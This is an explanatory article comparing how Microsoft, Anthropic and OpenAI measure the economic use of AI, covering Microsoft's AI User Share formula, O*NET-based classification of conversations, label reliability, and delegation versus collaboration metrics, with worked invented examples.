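# How Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI measure the economic use of AI

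## The three research programmes and how Microsoft counts AI users

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Three of the companies that sell it, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, also publish research on how people use it. Governments, journalists and economists use that research to assess which countries are adopting AI and which jobs it may change. The companies' systems record what users did, which is a large advantage over surveys that rely on people's memories, but each company mostly holds records of its own customers.

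Microsoft's research comes from two separate groups. One estimates how many people use AI at all. It consists of the AI Economy Institute, which Microsoft calls its flagship think tank, and the AI for Good Lab, which houses the institute and supplies its data. The institute published its first country-by-country estimates in November 2025 in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) describes two companion indices, one for where technical breakthroughs happen and one for where the infrastructure exists to run AI at scale. The estimates of use are based on telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker. These records come mainly from Windows computers and show visits to AI websites.

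The other group, at Microsoft Research, studies what people do with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. In July 2025, Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues there published *Working with AI*, a study of 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Copilot during 2024. They studied the activities in those conversations and did not estimate how many people in a country use AI.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began its Economic Index in February 2025. It publishes a new report every few months, with data files that anyone can download. At first the reports covered conversations in the Claude app, which Anthropic's Clio system groups without staff reading them. In September 2025 the company added figures by country and a sample of API traffic, which is use of Claude by other software, mostly run by businesses and developers.

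OpenAI's research programme came last. Aaron Chatterji and a team of OpenAI staff and academic economists released *How People Use ChatGPT* in September 2025, when the product had about 700 million weekly users. The paper covers consumer accounts but not the plans that employers buy. OpenAI has since published further figures under the name Signals.

These differences in coverage determine who is counted. For example, OpenAI's 2025 paper excludes an accountant whose employer pays for ChatGPT, but Microsoft's country estimates include that accountant if the office computer runs Windows and shares diagnostic data.

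### O*NET, the common vocabulary for work

Researchers at all three companies link conversations with AI to jobs using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, tasks and work activities. It describes about 1,000 occupations and about 19,000 tasks, each written for one occupation, such as an editor rewriting copy so that it reads better. O*NET also groups tasks into activities that recur across occupations, at three increasingly general levels: about 2,000 detailed work activities, 332 intermediate work activities (IWAs) and 41 generalized activities. For example, editing written materials is an IWA, and "Getting Information" is a generalized activity.

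A result stated in tasks can be tied to a particular job, but one stated in IWAs cannot, because lawyers, teachers and journalists all share activities such as editing.

Microsoft's count of AI users needs none of this. A record of a visit to ChatGPT carries no information about what the visitor typed.

### From a website visit to a national percentage

AI User Share is Microsoft's estimate of the percentage of a country's people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the method. In outline they multiply three numbers:

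AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The full calculation has more steps, and an invented country makes them easier to follow.

Microsoft's count begins with Windows PCs and tablets whose users let the company collect diagnostic data. In those logs, Misra and colleagues identify visits to 19 AI services, including Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Character.ai and regional services such as GigaChat. They keep only users who spent at least 90 minutes in a month, or an average of three minutes a day, using the Microsoft product, whether or not they used AI. This filter removes people who rarely use the device, perhaps because they do most of their browsing elsewhere, and who would lower the measured share of AI users. But a later step scales the result up using a count of all monthly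 active devices, and the paper describes no matching filter there, so a rate measured on regular users seems to be applied to occasional ones too.

Suppose that 40% of the remaining users in the invented country visited an AI service.

Many people refuse to share diagnostic data, particularly in parts of Europe. If a country's opt-in rate is above the global average, Misra and colleagues leave its raw share alone. If it is below, they blend the raw share with the global one:

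adjusted share = raw share × (a ÷ A) + global share × (1 − a ÷ A)

*a* is the country's opt-in rate and *A* is the global average. If the invented country's opt-in rate is half the average and the global share is 30%, its 40% share becomes half of 40% plus half of 30%, which is 35%.

Blending steadies estimates that would otherwise rest on little data. It also pulls estimates for countries with low opt-in rates towards the global share, so they partly follow the global trend. In the invented country, a two-point rise in the global share would add one point to the adjusted share even if nobody there had changed their habits. If people who refuse telemetry differ from people who allow it, blending does not correct the resulting bias.

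The next step is desktop access. Misra and colleagues take the number of active Windows devices and divide it by Windows' market share, which gives an estimate of all PCs and tablets. Dividing again by the working-age population gives devices per person. Because this ratio can exceed one in rich countries, they rescale it:

access = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

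Suppose the invented country has 0.80 devices per working-age person, the lowest country has 0.05 and the country at the 90th percentile has 1.40. The fraction is 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or 0.556, and the access figure is 0.6. Multiplying 35% by 0.6 gives 21% of the working-age population as desktop AI users.

This number is a country's position on a scale that runs from the least equipped country to the 90th percentile. In the formula it stands for the share of people with a desktop device, but it isn't based on a count of those people. A country at the top of the scale is treated as having full access, even if many of its devices are second machines in the same households. The least equipped country gets 0.1, however few of its people own a computer. Misra and colleagues added that floor because some estimates looked unrealistically low without it.

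The telemetry mostly misses phones, so Misra and colleagues next add an estimate of mobile users. They multiply the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, as published by StatCounter, a web analytics firm. Where that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the average instead. With a ratio of 0.8, the invented country gains 16.8% from mobile users.

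Adding 21% and 16.8% would double-count anyone who uses AI on both devices. Misra and colleagues estimate the overlap by assuming that the two kinds of use are statistically independent, meaning that desktop AI users are as likely as anyone else to use AI on a phone. The overlap is then 21% of 16.8%, or about 3.5 percentage points, which makes the final AI User Share about 34.3%.

The independence assumption is surely wrong here, because people who use ChatGPT at a desk are more likely to have it on their phone. The true overlap is therefore larger, and the published share is too high. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a slight overestimate, but in the invented country it could be larger. The total there would be 37.8% if none of the phone users also used AI on a desktop, 29.4% if half did, and 21% if all did. The independence assumption puts the answer near the top of that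 range.

Two other assumptions are untested. One is that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same proportion as overall web traffic. The other is that people behave similarly on both, and that this relationship is stable over time. Misra and colleagues say these assumptions are difficult to validate, and add that the scaling doesn't change the underlying desktop trends. That point is fair for a country where most people have computers, but it helps less where phones dominate. With a desktop share of 3% and a mobile ratio of 3, the formula gives 11.7%, about three quarters of which is extrapolated.

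### What the estimates can support

Microsoft publishes figures for 147 economies, but Misra and colleagues could make separate estimates for only 111 of them. Microsoft uses a regional average for the other 36. Nigeria, Ghana, Niger and eight other West African countries all have the same AI User Share, 8.71%, in the 2025 table. Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited for Russia and Iran, and partly for China.

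Two of the paper's headline results look weaker given the formula behind them. The first is a strong rank correlation, 0.83, between AI User Share and GDP per person. Richer countries probably do use more AI, but the formula includes desktop access, and people in richer countries own more computers, so part of the correlation comes from the formula itself.

The second concerns poor countries. When Misra and colleagues divided AI User Share by the proportion of people with internet access, Zambia rose from 12% to 34% and Pakistan from 10% to 33%. Across the 15 countries with the lowest internet access, AI use among connected people averaged 23%, against 20% elsewhere. They conclude that the main barrier is access, not lack of demand. This may well be right, but people who are online in a country where most are not tend to be better off and better educated, and the floor of 0.1 raises the numerator.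 The division can also mislead. Burundi has very few internet users and its AI share is a regional average, and the table puts AI use among its connected population at 55%. The paper's chart of low-access countries omits such cases.

A South Korean survey, by contrast, suggests that Microsoft undercounts AI users. Telecompaper's *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited* (2026) describes a Bank of Korea survey that interviewed 16,342 employed people aged 18 to 64 in August and September 2026 and found that 66.5% used generative AI at work. Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter was 40.6% of everyone aged 15 to 64, as Nam (2026) reported in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. The difference between the two populations is too small to explain the gap. Roughly seven in ten South Koreans of working age have a job, so the survey implies that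 about 46% of the age group use AI at work, without counting students or private use. Respondents may have exaggerated their use. They may also have included AI features inside office software, which Microsoft's list of 19 chatbots and similar services would largely miss.

The list also omits dedicated coding tools, where much of the heaviest AI use happened by 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) discusses these tools for several pages and notes that uploads of code changes to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, rose 78% in a year. A developer who works with an AI agent in a terminal and never opens a chatbot website would not count towards the AI User Share in the same report.

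The estimated percentage could therefore be too high or too low. In a country where desktops are common and many users share telemetry, changes in the estimate over time deserve more confidence than the percentage itself.

### The series so far

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
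| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The columns are unevenly spaced in time. The world share rose 1.2 points over half a year, then 1.5 points in the next quarter and 1.0 point in the quarter after that. Growth therefore sped up in early 2026 and slowed in the spring.

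Microsoft released the second-quarter edition on 21 September 2026, and it appears to be the latest. *한국 AI이용률 세계 12위* (천, 2026) was still reporting its ranking in the Korean business press on 20 November. Accounts of the edition disagree about the AI adoption rate in the United Arab Emirates. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1%, which is the previous quarter's figure, while a Thai-language summary published by the news site RYT9 (2026) gives 73.3%. The correct figure is 73.3%. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) described the Emirates as extending their lead over Singapore, and the lead grew from 6.7 points to 9.0 if the rate was 73.3% but would have shrunk if it was 70.1%.

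MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) wrongly describes the measure as the number of people who use AI daily. Microsoft counts people who used a generative AI product during the period, and the technical paper mentions no minimum number of visits, so the 18.8% includes both daily users and people who used a product once. The US share rose by 1.7 points, so adoption did not stall as the title says, although the country's rank stayed at 21st.

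From early 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, AI use grew by nearly the same proportion in the Global North and the Global South, Microsoft's groupings of richer and poorer countries. Use in the North went from 1.75 to 1.78 times use in the South. The gap between them grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, as happens when two unequal shares grow at about the same rate. Microsoft's commentary stresses this widening gap. In its first-quarter report, Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North was growing more than twice as fast, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3), but the growth rates were about 11% and 9%.

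The same report lists Iran and Russia among the fifteen fastest-growing economies since June 2025, with rises of 31% and 25%. Misra and colleagues had warned that data for both countries was limited, but the list includes no such warning.

The first-quarter report still cites the November 2025 paper for its method. But both the report and Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, the January 2026 edition, list internet penetration among the adjustments. The paper's formula has no such term, and the paper uses internet access only for the secondary figure on connected people. The difference may be loose wording. If it is a change of method, Microsoft has not documented it, and the early and late columns of the table would not be strictly comparable.

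### Why the companies rank countries differently

Anthropic and OpenAI also compare countries, but they measure the volume of use, and each covers only its own product. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. OpenAI's Signals data give ChatGPT messages per capita. Microsoft counts users across rival products but does not measure how much they use them.

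Counting users can rank places differently from counting messages. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 40 people send five messages each, which gives an AI User Share of 40% and an average of two messages per resident. In another town of the same size, ten people send 50 messages each, which gives a share of 10% and an average of five messages per resident. The first town ranks higher by AI User Share and the second by messages per resident, and both rankings are correct.

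Something like this happens with real countries. The figures below set Microsoft's mid-2025 ranking beside the one in Anthropic's September 2025 report.

| | AI User Share | Microsoft rank | Anthropic usage index | Anthropic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 2 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Israel | 33.9% | 12 | 7.0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 25 | 3.7 | 5 |

Singapore comes second on both Microsoft's and Anthropic's lists, which suggests that its people are unusually keen AI users, whatever the product or definition. The United Arab Emirates, first on Microsoft's list, was not in Anthropic's top five. Israel leads on Claude use, but its share of AI users is only middling for a rich country. One possible explanation is that Claude was especially popular with programmers, and Israel has many of them. Another is that a small group of heavy users raises an index of volume but barely affects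 a count of people. Microsoft's logs distinguish visits to Claude from visits to ChatGPT, so breaking down each national total by service would help separate the two explanations, but the published ranking gives only the total.

In OpenAI's 2025 paper, Chatterji and colleagues measured weekly ChatGPT users as a share of internet users. They sorted countries into tenths by income per person and found faster growth in lower-income countries, which seems to contradict Microsoft's finding of a widening divide. Much of the conflict comes from the different denominators. Microsoft divides by everyone of working age, including people without internet access, while OpenAI leaves those people out. When Misra and colleagues restricted their own data to people with internet access, the countries with the least access ranked highest for AI use.

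## How conversations are matched to kinds of work

Researchers at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sort conversations by kind of work using classifiers, which are language models prompted to put a conversation or message into a predefined category. All three methods use terms from O*NET, but they can still label the same conversation differently.

In a hypothetical example, the owner of an online shop pastes a customer's email into a chatbot. The customer's parcel arrived late, and they want a refund. The owner asks for a polite reply offering half the money back, and then for a shorter version.

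### Anthropic: one task per conversation

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind Anthropic's figures. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio converts the topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose embeddings are close together. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy. The refund conversation would probably join a group about business correspondence.

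Anthropic's analysts see only the group summaries. Anthropic prompts the model to leave out private details, and a final check removes summaries that still contain them. Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, so rare uses disappear from the data.

These groups are topics, not O*NET tasks, so for *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Clio to arrange O*NET's task statements in a tree. For each conversation, Claude chooses a broad branch, then a smaller branch within it, and so on down to one task. The refund conversation might be matched to resolving customers' billing complaints, which is a task of customer service representatives, or to answering letters about unsatisfactory service, which is a task of correspondence clerks. Handa and colleagues warn that a task label does not reveal the user's job, and the shop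 owner in this example has neither of those jobs. They also tried allowing several tasks per conversation and got very similar results, so the limit of one task probably has little effect on the totals.

Anthropic changed two parts of this method in its June 2026 edition. Earlier editions each used conversations from a single week, while the new one samples continuously. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week would have exaggerated tax work. Anthropic also added a classifier that sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 types of output. Anthropic found an output in 93% of conversations, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). The refund reply would count as an email draft, a type that makes up 7% of work conversations.

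### Microsoft: every activity that fits

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses the 332 intermediate work activities (IWAs) to label each conversation twice, once for the work the person is trying to do (the user goal) and once for the work the AI does in reply (the AI action).

OpenAI's GPT-4o summarises the user's goal and the AI's action in each conversation in the style of an intermediate work activity (IWA), with four rewordings of each. The researchers compare the embeddings of these summaries with those of all 332 IWA titles and rank the titles by similarity. GPT-4o then goes through each ranking in batches of 20 and accepts or rejects each IWA.

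In the refund conversation, the user goal would include responding to customer problems. The AI action would more likely include editing written materials, since the chatbot does not deal with the customer. In 40% of real conversations, the two lists of IWAs do not overlap. On average, a conversation gets about three IWAs for the user goal and six for the AI action. Tomlinson and colleagues divide each conversation equally among its labels, so each of three user goals gets a third. An IWA's total across the sample is its activity share.

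### OpenAI: one message at a time

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classifies single messages, partly because some people keep one long-running conversation that jumps between topics. A classifier assigns each message to one intermediate work activity (IWA), using up to ten earlier messages as context. Other classifiers label the message's topic and whether it concerns work.

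The shop owner's first message would probably count as responding to a customer, and the request for a shorter version as editing. If the owner asked for eight more revisions, OpenAI would count eight more editing messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft would still count one conversation.

OpenAI's later study of employer accounts, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), sorts messages into 60 task categories of its own instead of using O*NET's. The list includes private and public "personal" messages but has no category named for business correspondence, so it is unclear where the refund reply would go.

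### How reliable the labels are

Tomlinson and colleagues checked their classifier on 195 conversations, using 95 to tune the prompts and 100 for the final test. Three team members independently marked which of 20 candidate IWAs fitted each user goal and which of another 20 fitted each AI action. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between a person and the model.

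Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high here because most IWAs do not fit most conversations, so two people who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Suppose two people each judge the same 1,000 candidates and accept 50, with 27 in common. They agree on 95.4% of the candidates. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is 0.049 ÷ 0.095, or 0.52. At a kappa of about 0.40, they would share about 22 of their 50 choices.

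A single label is therefore weak evidence about a single conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this to the vague boundaries between IWAs, and say there is often a good case for and against a label. Totals over 100,000 conversations can still be accurate if the errors roughly cancel out, but not if the model consistently picks one activity over a similar one. The test also drew candidates only from the 100 highest-ranked IWAs for each conversation, so it does not measure the error rate for the other 232.

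OpenAI's human check looks weaker. Tomlinson and colleagues report that OpenAI's two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.27 on a similar task. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, objects that the validation used 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. That is enough for a rough check of a simple label such as work or non-work, but far too few for 332 IWAs, most of which are unlikely to have appeared in the sample.

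Anthropic's best-known figure is much higher, but it comes from an easier test. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. The test was easier because a model wrote each conversation to fit a category, while real conversations often fit several. It also covered topics rather than O*NET tasks, for which Handa and colleagues ran a separate human check. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) checked newer measures, such as task success, by comparing Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. They claim only "directional accuracy", meaning that a higher score should usually indicate more of the thing measured.

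### The AI applicability score

Tomlinson and colleagues combine their labels into an AI applicability score for each occupation. The user-goal half of the score is a sum over the occupation's IWAs:

user-goal score = Σ (covered × completion × scope × weight)

*Covered* is 1 if the IWA has an activity share of at least 0.05%, and 0 otherwise. *Completion* is the share of the IWA's conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, according to a model's classification. *Scope* is the share in which the AI showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. *Weight* is the IWA's importance in the occupation, which the researchers calculate from O*NET's surveys of workers.

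For an invented occupation with three activities, the sum looks like this:

| Activity | Weight | Covered | Completion | Scope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to customers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Editing documents | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.084 |
| Inspecting returned goods | 0.2 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| **User-goal score** | | | | | **0.284** |

The AI-action score uses the same formula but leaves physical tasks out of the weights, because a chatbot cannot do them. If this score were 0.200, the occupation's overall score would be the average of the two scores, 0.242.

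Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare occupations, and this score does not mean that AI can do 24% of the job. It depends heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, which is 50 conversations in a sample of 100,000. If a few more people asked about inspecting returned goods and the activity crossed the cut-off, with completion and scope both at 0.5, the user-goal score would rise from 0.284 to 0.334. The researchers chose the cut-off to separate occupations as well as possible, and the ranking changes little when they move it.

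Completion and scope are noisier than the activity labels. In a later test on WildChat, people agreed about completion at a kappa of only 0.25. But ranking occupations by coverage alone gives nearly the same order as using all three terms (a rank correlation of 0.88). Completion and scope matter a great deal for a few jobs. Including them moves telemarketers from 69th place to 8th. It also drops graphic designers from the top 3% to the middle of the list, because Copilot was poor at visual design in 2024.

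Scores from different studies are harder to compare. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to M365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They gave computer and mathematical jobs a score of 0.64, while Tomlinson and colleagues had given computer occupations 0.29. Better AI and a more work-focused product may explain much of the increase, but the methods also differed. Counts and colleagues used smaller models as classifiers and considered only the 20 most likely IWAs. Their paper also describes the scope threshold inconsistently, as "significant" in one place and "moderate" in another.

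### Coding on Claude, writing on ChatGPT, information work on Copilot

Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of Claude conversations to computer and mathematical occupations. By November 2025, the share was 34% in the Claude app and 46% in API traffic, according to Appel and colleagues. A later chapter of their report gives 36% and 52%, so differences of a few points mean little. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while writing made up 28% of all messages and about 40% of work-related ones. Tomlinson and colleagues found mostly information work in conversations with the consumer version of Copilot, such as gathering facts, explaining and writing.

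Claude probably does attract more programmers than ChatGPT, but the companies' definitions make the gap look larger. OpenAI calculates its share from all messages, 73% of which were personal. Technical help, the broader category that contains programming, makes up 5% of all messages but 10% of work messages. Anthropic's occupational category also covers more than coding. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio's own topic groups, coding made up 15–25% of conversations both on Claude and in two public collections of chatbot logs, one of them WildChat. The difference between Claude and other chatbots looks much smaller when they are measured the same way, though the people in those collections may not be typical ChatGPT users.

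Counts and colleagues compared M365 Copilot with ChatGPT and estimate that 82–89% of M365 Copilot chat is for work, compared with 27% of ChatGPT use. Writing is the most common use of both when only ChatGPT's work messages are counted. The shares for seeking information and practical guidance are nearly reversed between the two, with information seeking more common on M365 Copilot and practical guidance more common on ChatGPT.

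This reversal is partly due to the product. M365 Copilot can search an employer's files and emails, and about a third of the information requests it receives concern the company itself. Differences in definitions may explain some of the rest, because Counts and colleagues matched their categories to OpenAI's by hand. For example, they counted analysing Excel data as technical help, which raises that category's share of M365 Copilot use (14%, against 10% for ChatGPT at work). Their data also omit AI features used directly inside a document or email, so the refund reply would not have counted if the shop owner had clicked a button in Outlook to draft it.

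Most of these results rely on occupations inferred from what people typed. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues also linked ChatGPT messages to users' actual occupations, and found similar use across them. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was among the top two work activities in every occupational group with enough data to compare, including sales, where it ranked above selling. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found a similar pattern in employer accounts. Finance staff asked more about finance, but documentation, technical help and drafting messages were common across job types.

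### Wages and the reach of AI across jobs

Tomlinson and colleagues found almost no relationship between an occupation's wage and its AI applicability. The correlation was 0.13, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. They weighted each occupation by its number of workers, so large, modestly paid groups such as sales and office staff strongly influenced the result. When every occupation counts equally, the correlation rises to 0.17 for user goals and 0.32 for AI actions.

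Anthropic's results are compatible with this weak correlation, although they seem to conflict with it. Handa and colleagues found that Claude use peaked in the upper quarter of wages, among jobs such as programming, and was low for both waiters and anaesthetists. A curve that rises and then falls in this way can produce a weak correlation. The two companies also measure different things. Heavy use of Claude for coding raises programmers' share of Claude use, whereas in Microsoft's score an activity counts as covered whether it just passes the cut-off or exceeds it a hundredfold.

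The June 2026 edition adds that conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as those matched to the worst-paid third. The type of output accounted for about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens, since apps take far more tokens than explanations.

Microsoft's scores agree fairly well (a correlation of 0.73) with earlier predictions by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had annotators estimate which tasks a language model could speed up by half. This agreement is encouraging because the predictions come from judgments about tasks, while Microsoft's scores come from real use. But the two aren't fully independent, since both rely on O*NET's account of what each job involves. The predictions appear to have underestimated AI's relevance to proofreaders and software developers.

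Anthropic also estimates the share of each occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. Handa and colleagues found Claude use in at least a quarter of the tasks of 36% of occupations, and in at least three quarters of the tasks of 4%. Appel and colleagues later raised the first figure to 49%. AI probably spread to more tasks during 2025, but the size of the increase is uncertain. In the first study, a task counted as used once it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts, or 0.0015% of a million-conversation sample. With a larger sample, more tasks would meet that threshold even if people used Claude in the same way.

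Tomlinson and colleagues reject this kind of statistic altogether. In their own data, the share of the workforce with AI use in half of its tasks could be close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on whether a task needed 1% or 0.01% of conversations to count. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), an independent study, matched WildChat conversations to O*NET tasks and found AI use in three quarters of tasks for only 0.4% of occupations, a tenth of Anthropic's figure. The objection is convincing because these percentages mean little without the threshold and the sample size, and neither usually appears beside the headline number.

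### What O*NET leaves out

O*NET describes existing American jobs. New kinds of work have no entry, so a classifier must either force them into an older task or leave them out. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 edition found a group of conversations about designing AI agents, a new kind of work.

Another problem is that O*NET describes American occupations, which may not match work in other countries. A shopkeeper in Lagos may do the buying, bookkeeping and repairs that O*NET divides among several occupations. Tomlinson and colleagues used only American conversations for this reason, but Anthropic, OpenAI, and Counts and colleagues apply the same categories to users in many countries. O*NET also omits unpaid work, such as running a household or volunteering.

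Some very common activities barely appear in O*NET. Counts and colleagues found that editing made up a far larger share of M365 Copilot use than of the work recorded in O*NET for banking, consulting or manufacturing. They suggest that nearly everyone edits text, but editing is listed as an official activity for few occupations. A comparison with O*NET can therefore make AI use look concentrated in a rare activity when people are using it for an ordinary part of their jobs.

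*Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) splits O*NET's tasks into smaller activities, which should make it easier to say where AI fits, but the split leaves out how those activities connect. For example, before answering a complaint, a shop owner has to check when the parcel arrived, decide whether the customer is worth keeping and remember what the last customer who complained was offered. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that this "connecting glue" is part of a job's value, but their score doesn't measure it.

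## Whether people delegate work to AI or do it together

One person might ask a chatbot for a finished reply to a customer and send it unread, while another works through every sentence with it. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each define this distinction differently. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that delegation had overtaken collaboration on Claude, and OpenAI reported that people valued ChatGPT most as an adviser.

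### Three sets of labels

Anthropic sorts conversations into five patterns, which Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, groups under two headings. Automation covers two of them:

- Directive: the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user automates a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.

Augmentation covers the other three:

- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on a task collaboratively.
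- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks for feedback on their own work.

OpenAI uses a classifier to label messages as Asking, Doing or Expressing. An Asking message seeks information or advice to inform the user or help with a decision. A Doing message requests an output, and an Expressing message does neither. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces a version of the classifier's prompt, whose examples of Doing include making an email more formal and drafting a report.

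Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft compare the user goal with the AI action instead of labeling delegation. The table shows how the three schemes would probably treat two invented requests.

| | "Translate this contract" | "What should I weigh before changing supplier?" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Directive (automation) | Learning (augmentation) |
| OpenAI | Doing | Asking |
| Microsoft, user goal | Translating a document | Choosing a supplier |
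| Microsoft, AI action | Translating a document | Advising on a purchase |

Here Doing matches automation and Asking matches augmentation, but the labels can stop matching if the request changes slightly. If the user went through the contract clause by clause, settling with Claude how to translate each legal term, Anthropic would label the conversation task iteration, which is a form of augmentation. OpenAI would still label each request for a translated clause Doing. If the user instead pasted in three suppliers' quotes and asked which to accept, OpenAI would probably label the request Asking, because the user wants advice. Anthropic could well label it directive, which is a form of automation, because Claude does the whole comparison in one reply.

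Anthropic's headings also fit some conversations poorly. A single question and answer counts as learning, and therefore as augmentation, although nobody has collaborated. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This counts as automation, although the user stayed involved. The shop owner's request for a shorter refund reply would probably count as automation too.

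### Anthropic's figures over time

| Data from | Automation (Claude app) | Augmentation (Claude app) | Directive alone (Claude app) | Automation (API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | about 75% |

In the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues reported that automation had exceeded augmentation for the first time in the August data. They suggested that better models needed fewer corrections, or that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. By November, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, had encouraged collaboration. It concluded that the August spike had overstated a real trend towards automation.

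Some of this movement may come from changes in the classifier. Appel and colleagues classified the August data with Claude Sonnet 4. When they reran it with the older Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%, which halves the rise since January. Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 for the November data, and the four-point fall in automation is no larger than the difference between the two earlier classifiers. The rise in directive conversations is better supported, because it also appeared with the older model and across many kinds of work.

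API requests aren't linked to earlier exchanges, so Anthropic classifies each one as a single prompt and response, which makes back-and-forth hard to detect. Businesses probably automate more through the API than people do in the app, but the 77% figure doesn't measure whether an employee checked the result afterwards.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 edition, covers a week in February. It reports a slight rise in augmentation in the Claude app and a sharp fall in automation in API traffic. The fall is odd because coding work was moving to the API through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the report describes that work as more automated. The report's summary also gives only a slight rise in API augmentation. If both statements about the API are right, many more API records must have matched none of the five patterns. Claude Code splits a job into many small API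 calls, and a call from the middle of a job may not fit any of the patterns.

### How much Claude decides

Anthropic's autonomy rating measures how much of the decision-making a user leaves to Claude, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translating a paragraph is highly automated but involves little autonomy, since the original text largely determines the answer. Building a website leaves Claude many more choices. In the November 2025 data, API traffic was far more automated than traffic in the Claude app, but app users gave Claude more autonomy on average.

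For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code overall, and higher for 26 of the 31 types of output. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when producing the same type of output, and the rest because they produced different types.

The difference between products is clearest for blog posts. In chat or Cowork, the median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but that does not explain the whole gap. Even among sessions that used a Sonnet model, autonomy was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems right, although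 people may also open Claude Code because they already intend to delegate the work.

### Advice on ChatGPT, production on Codex

In OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer accounts, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI takes the large share of Asking as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. Chatterji and colleagues likewise conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs.

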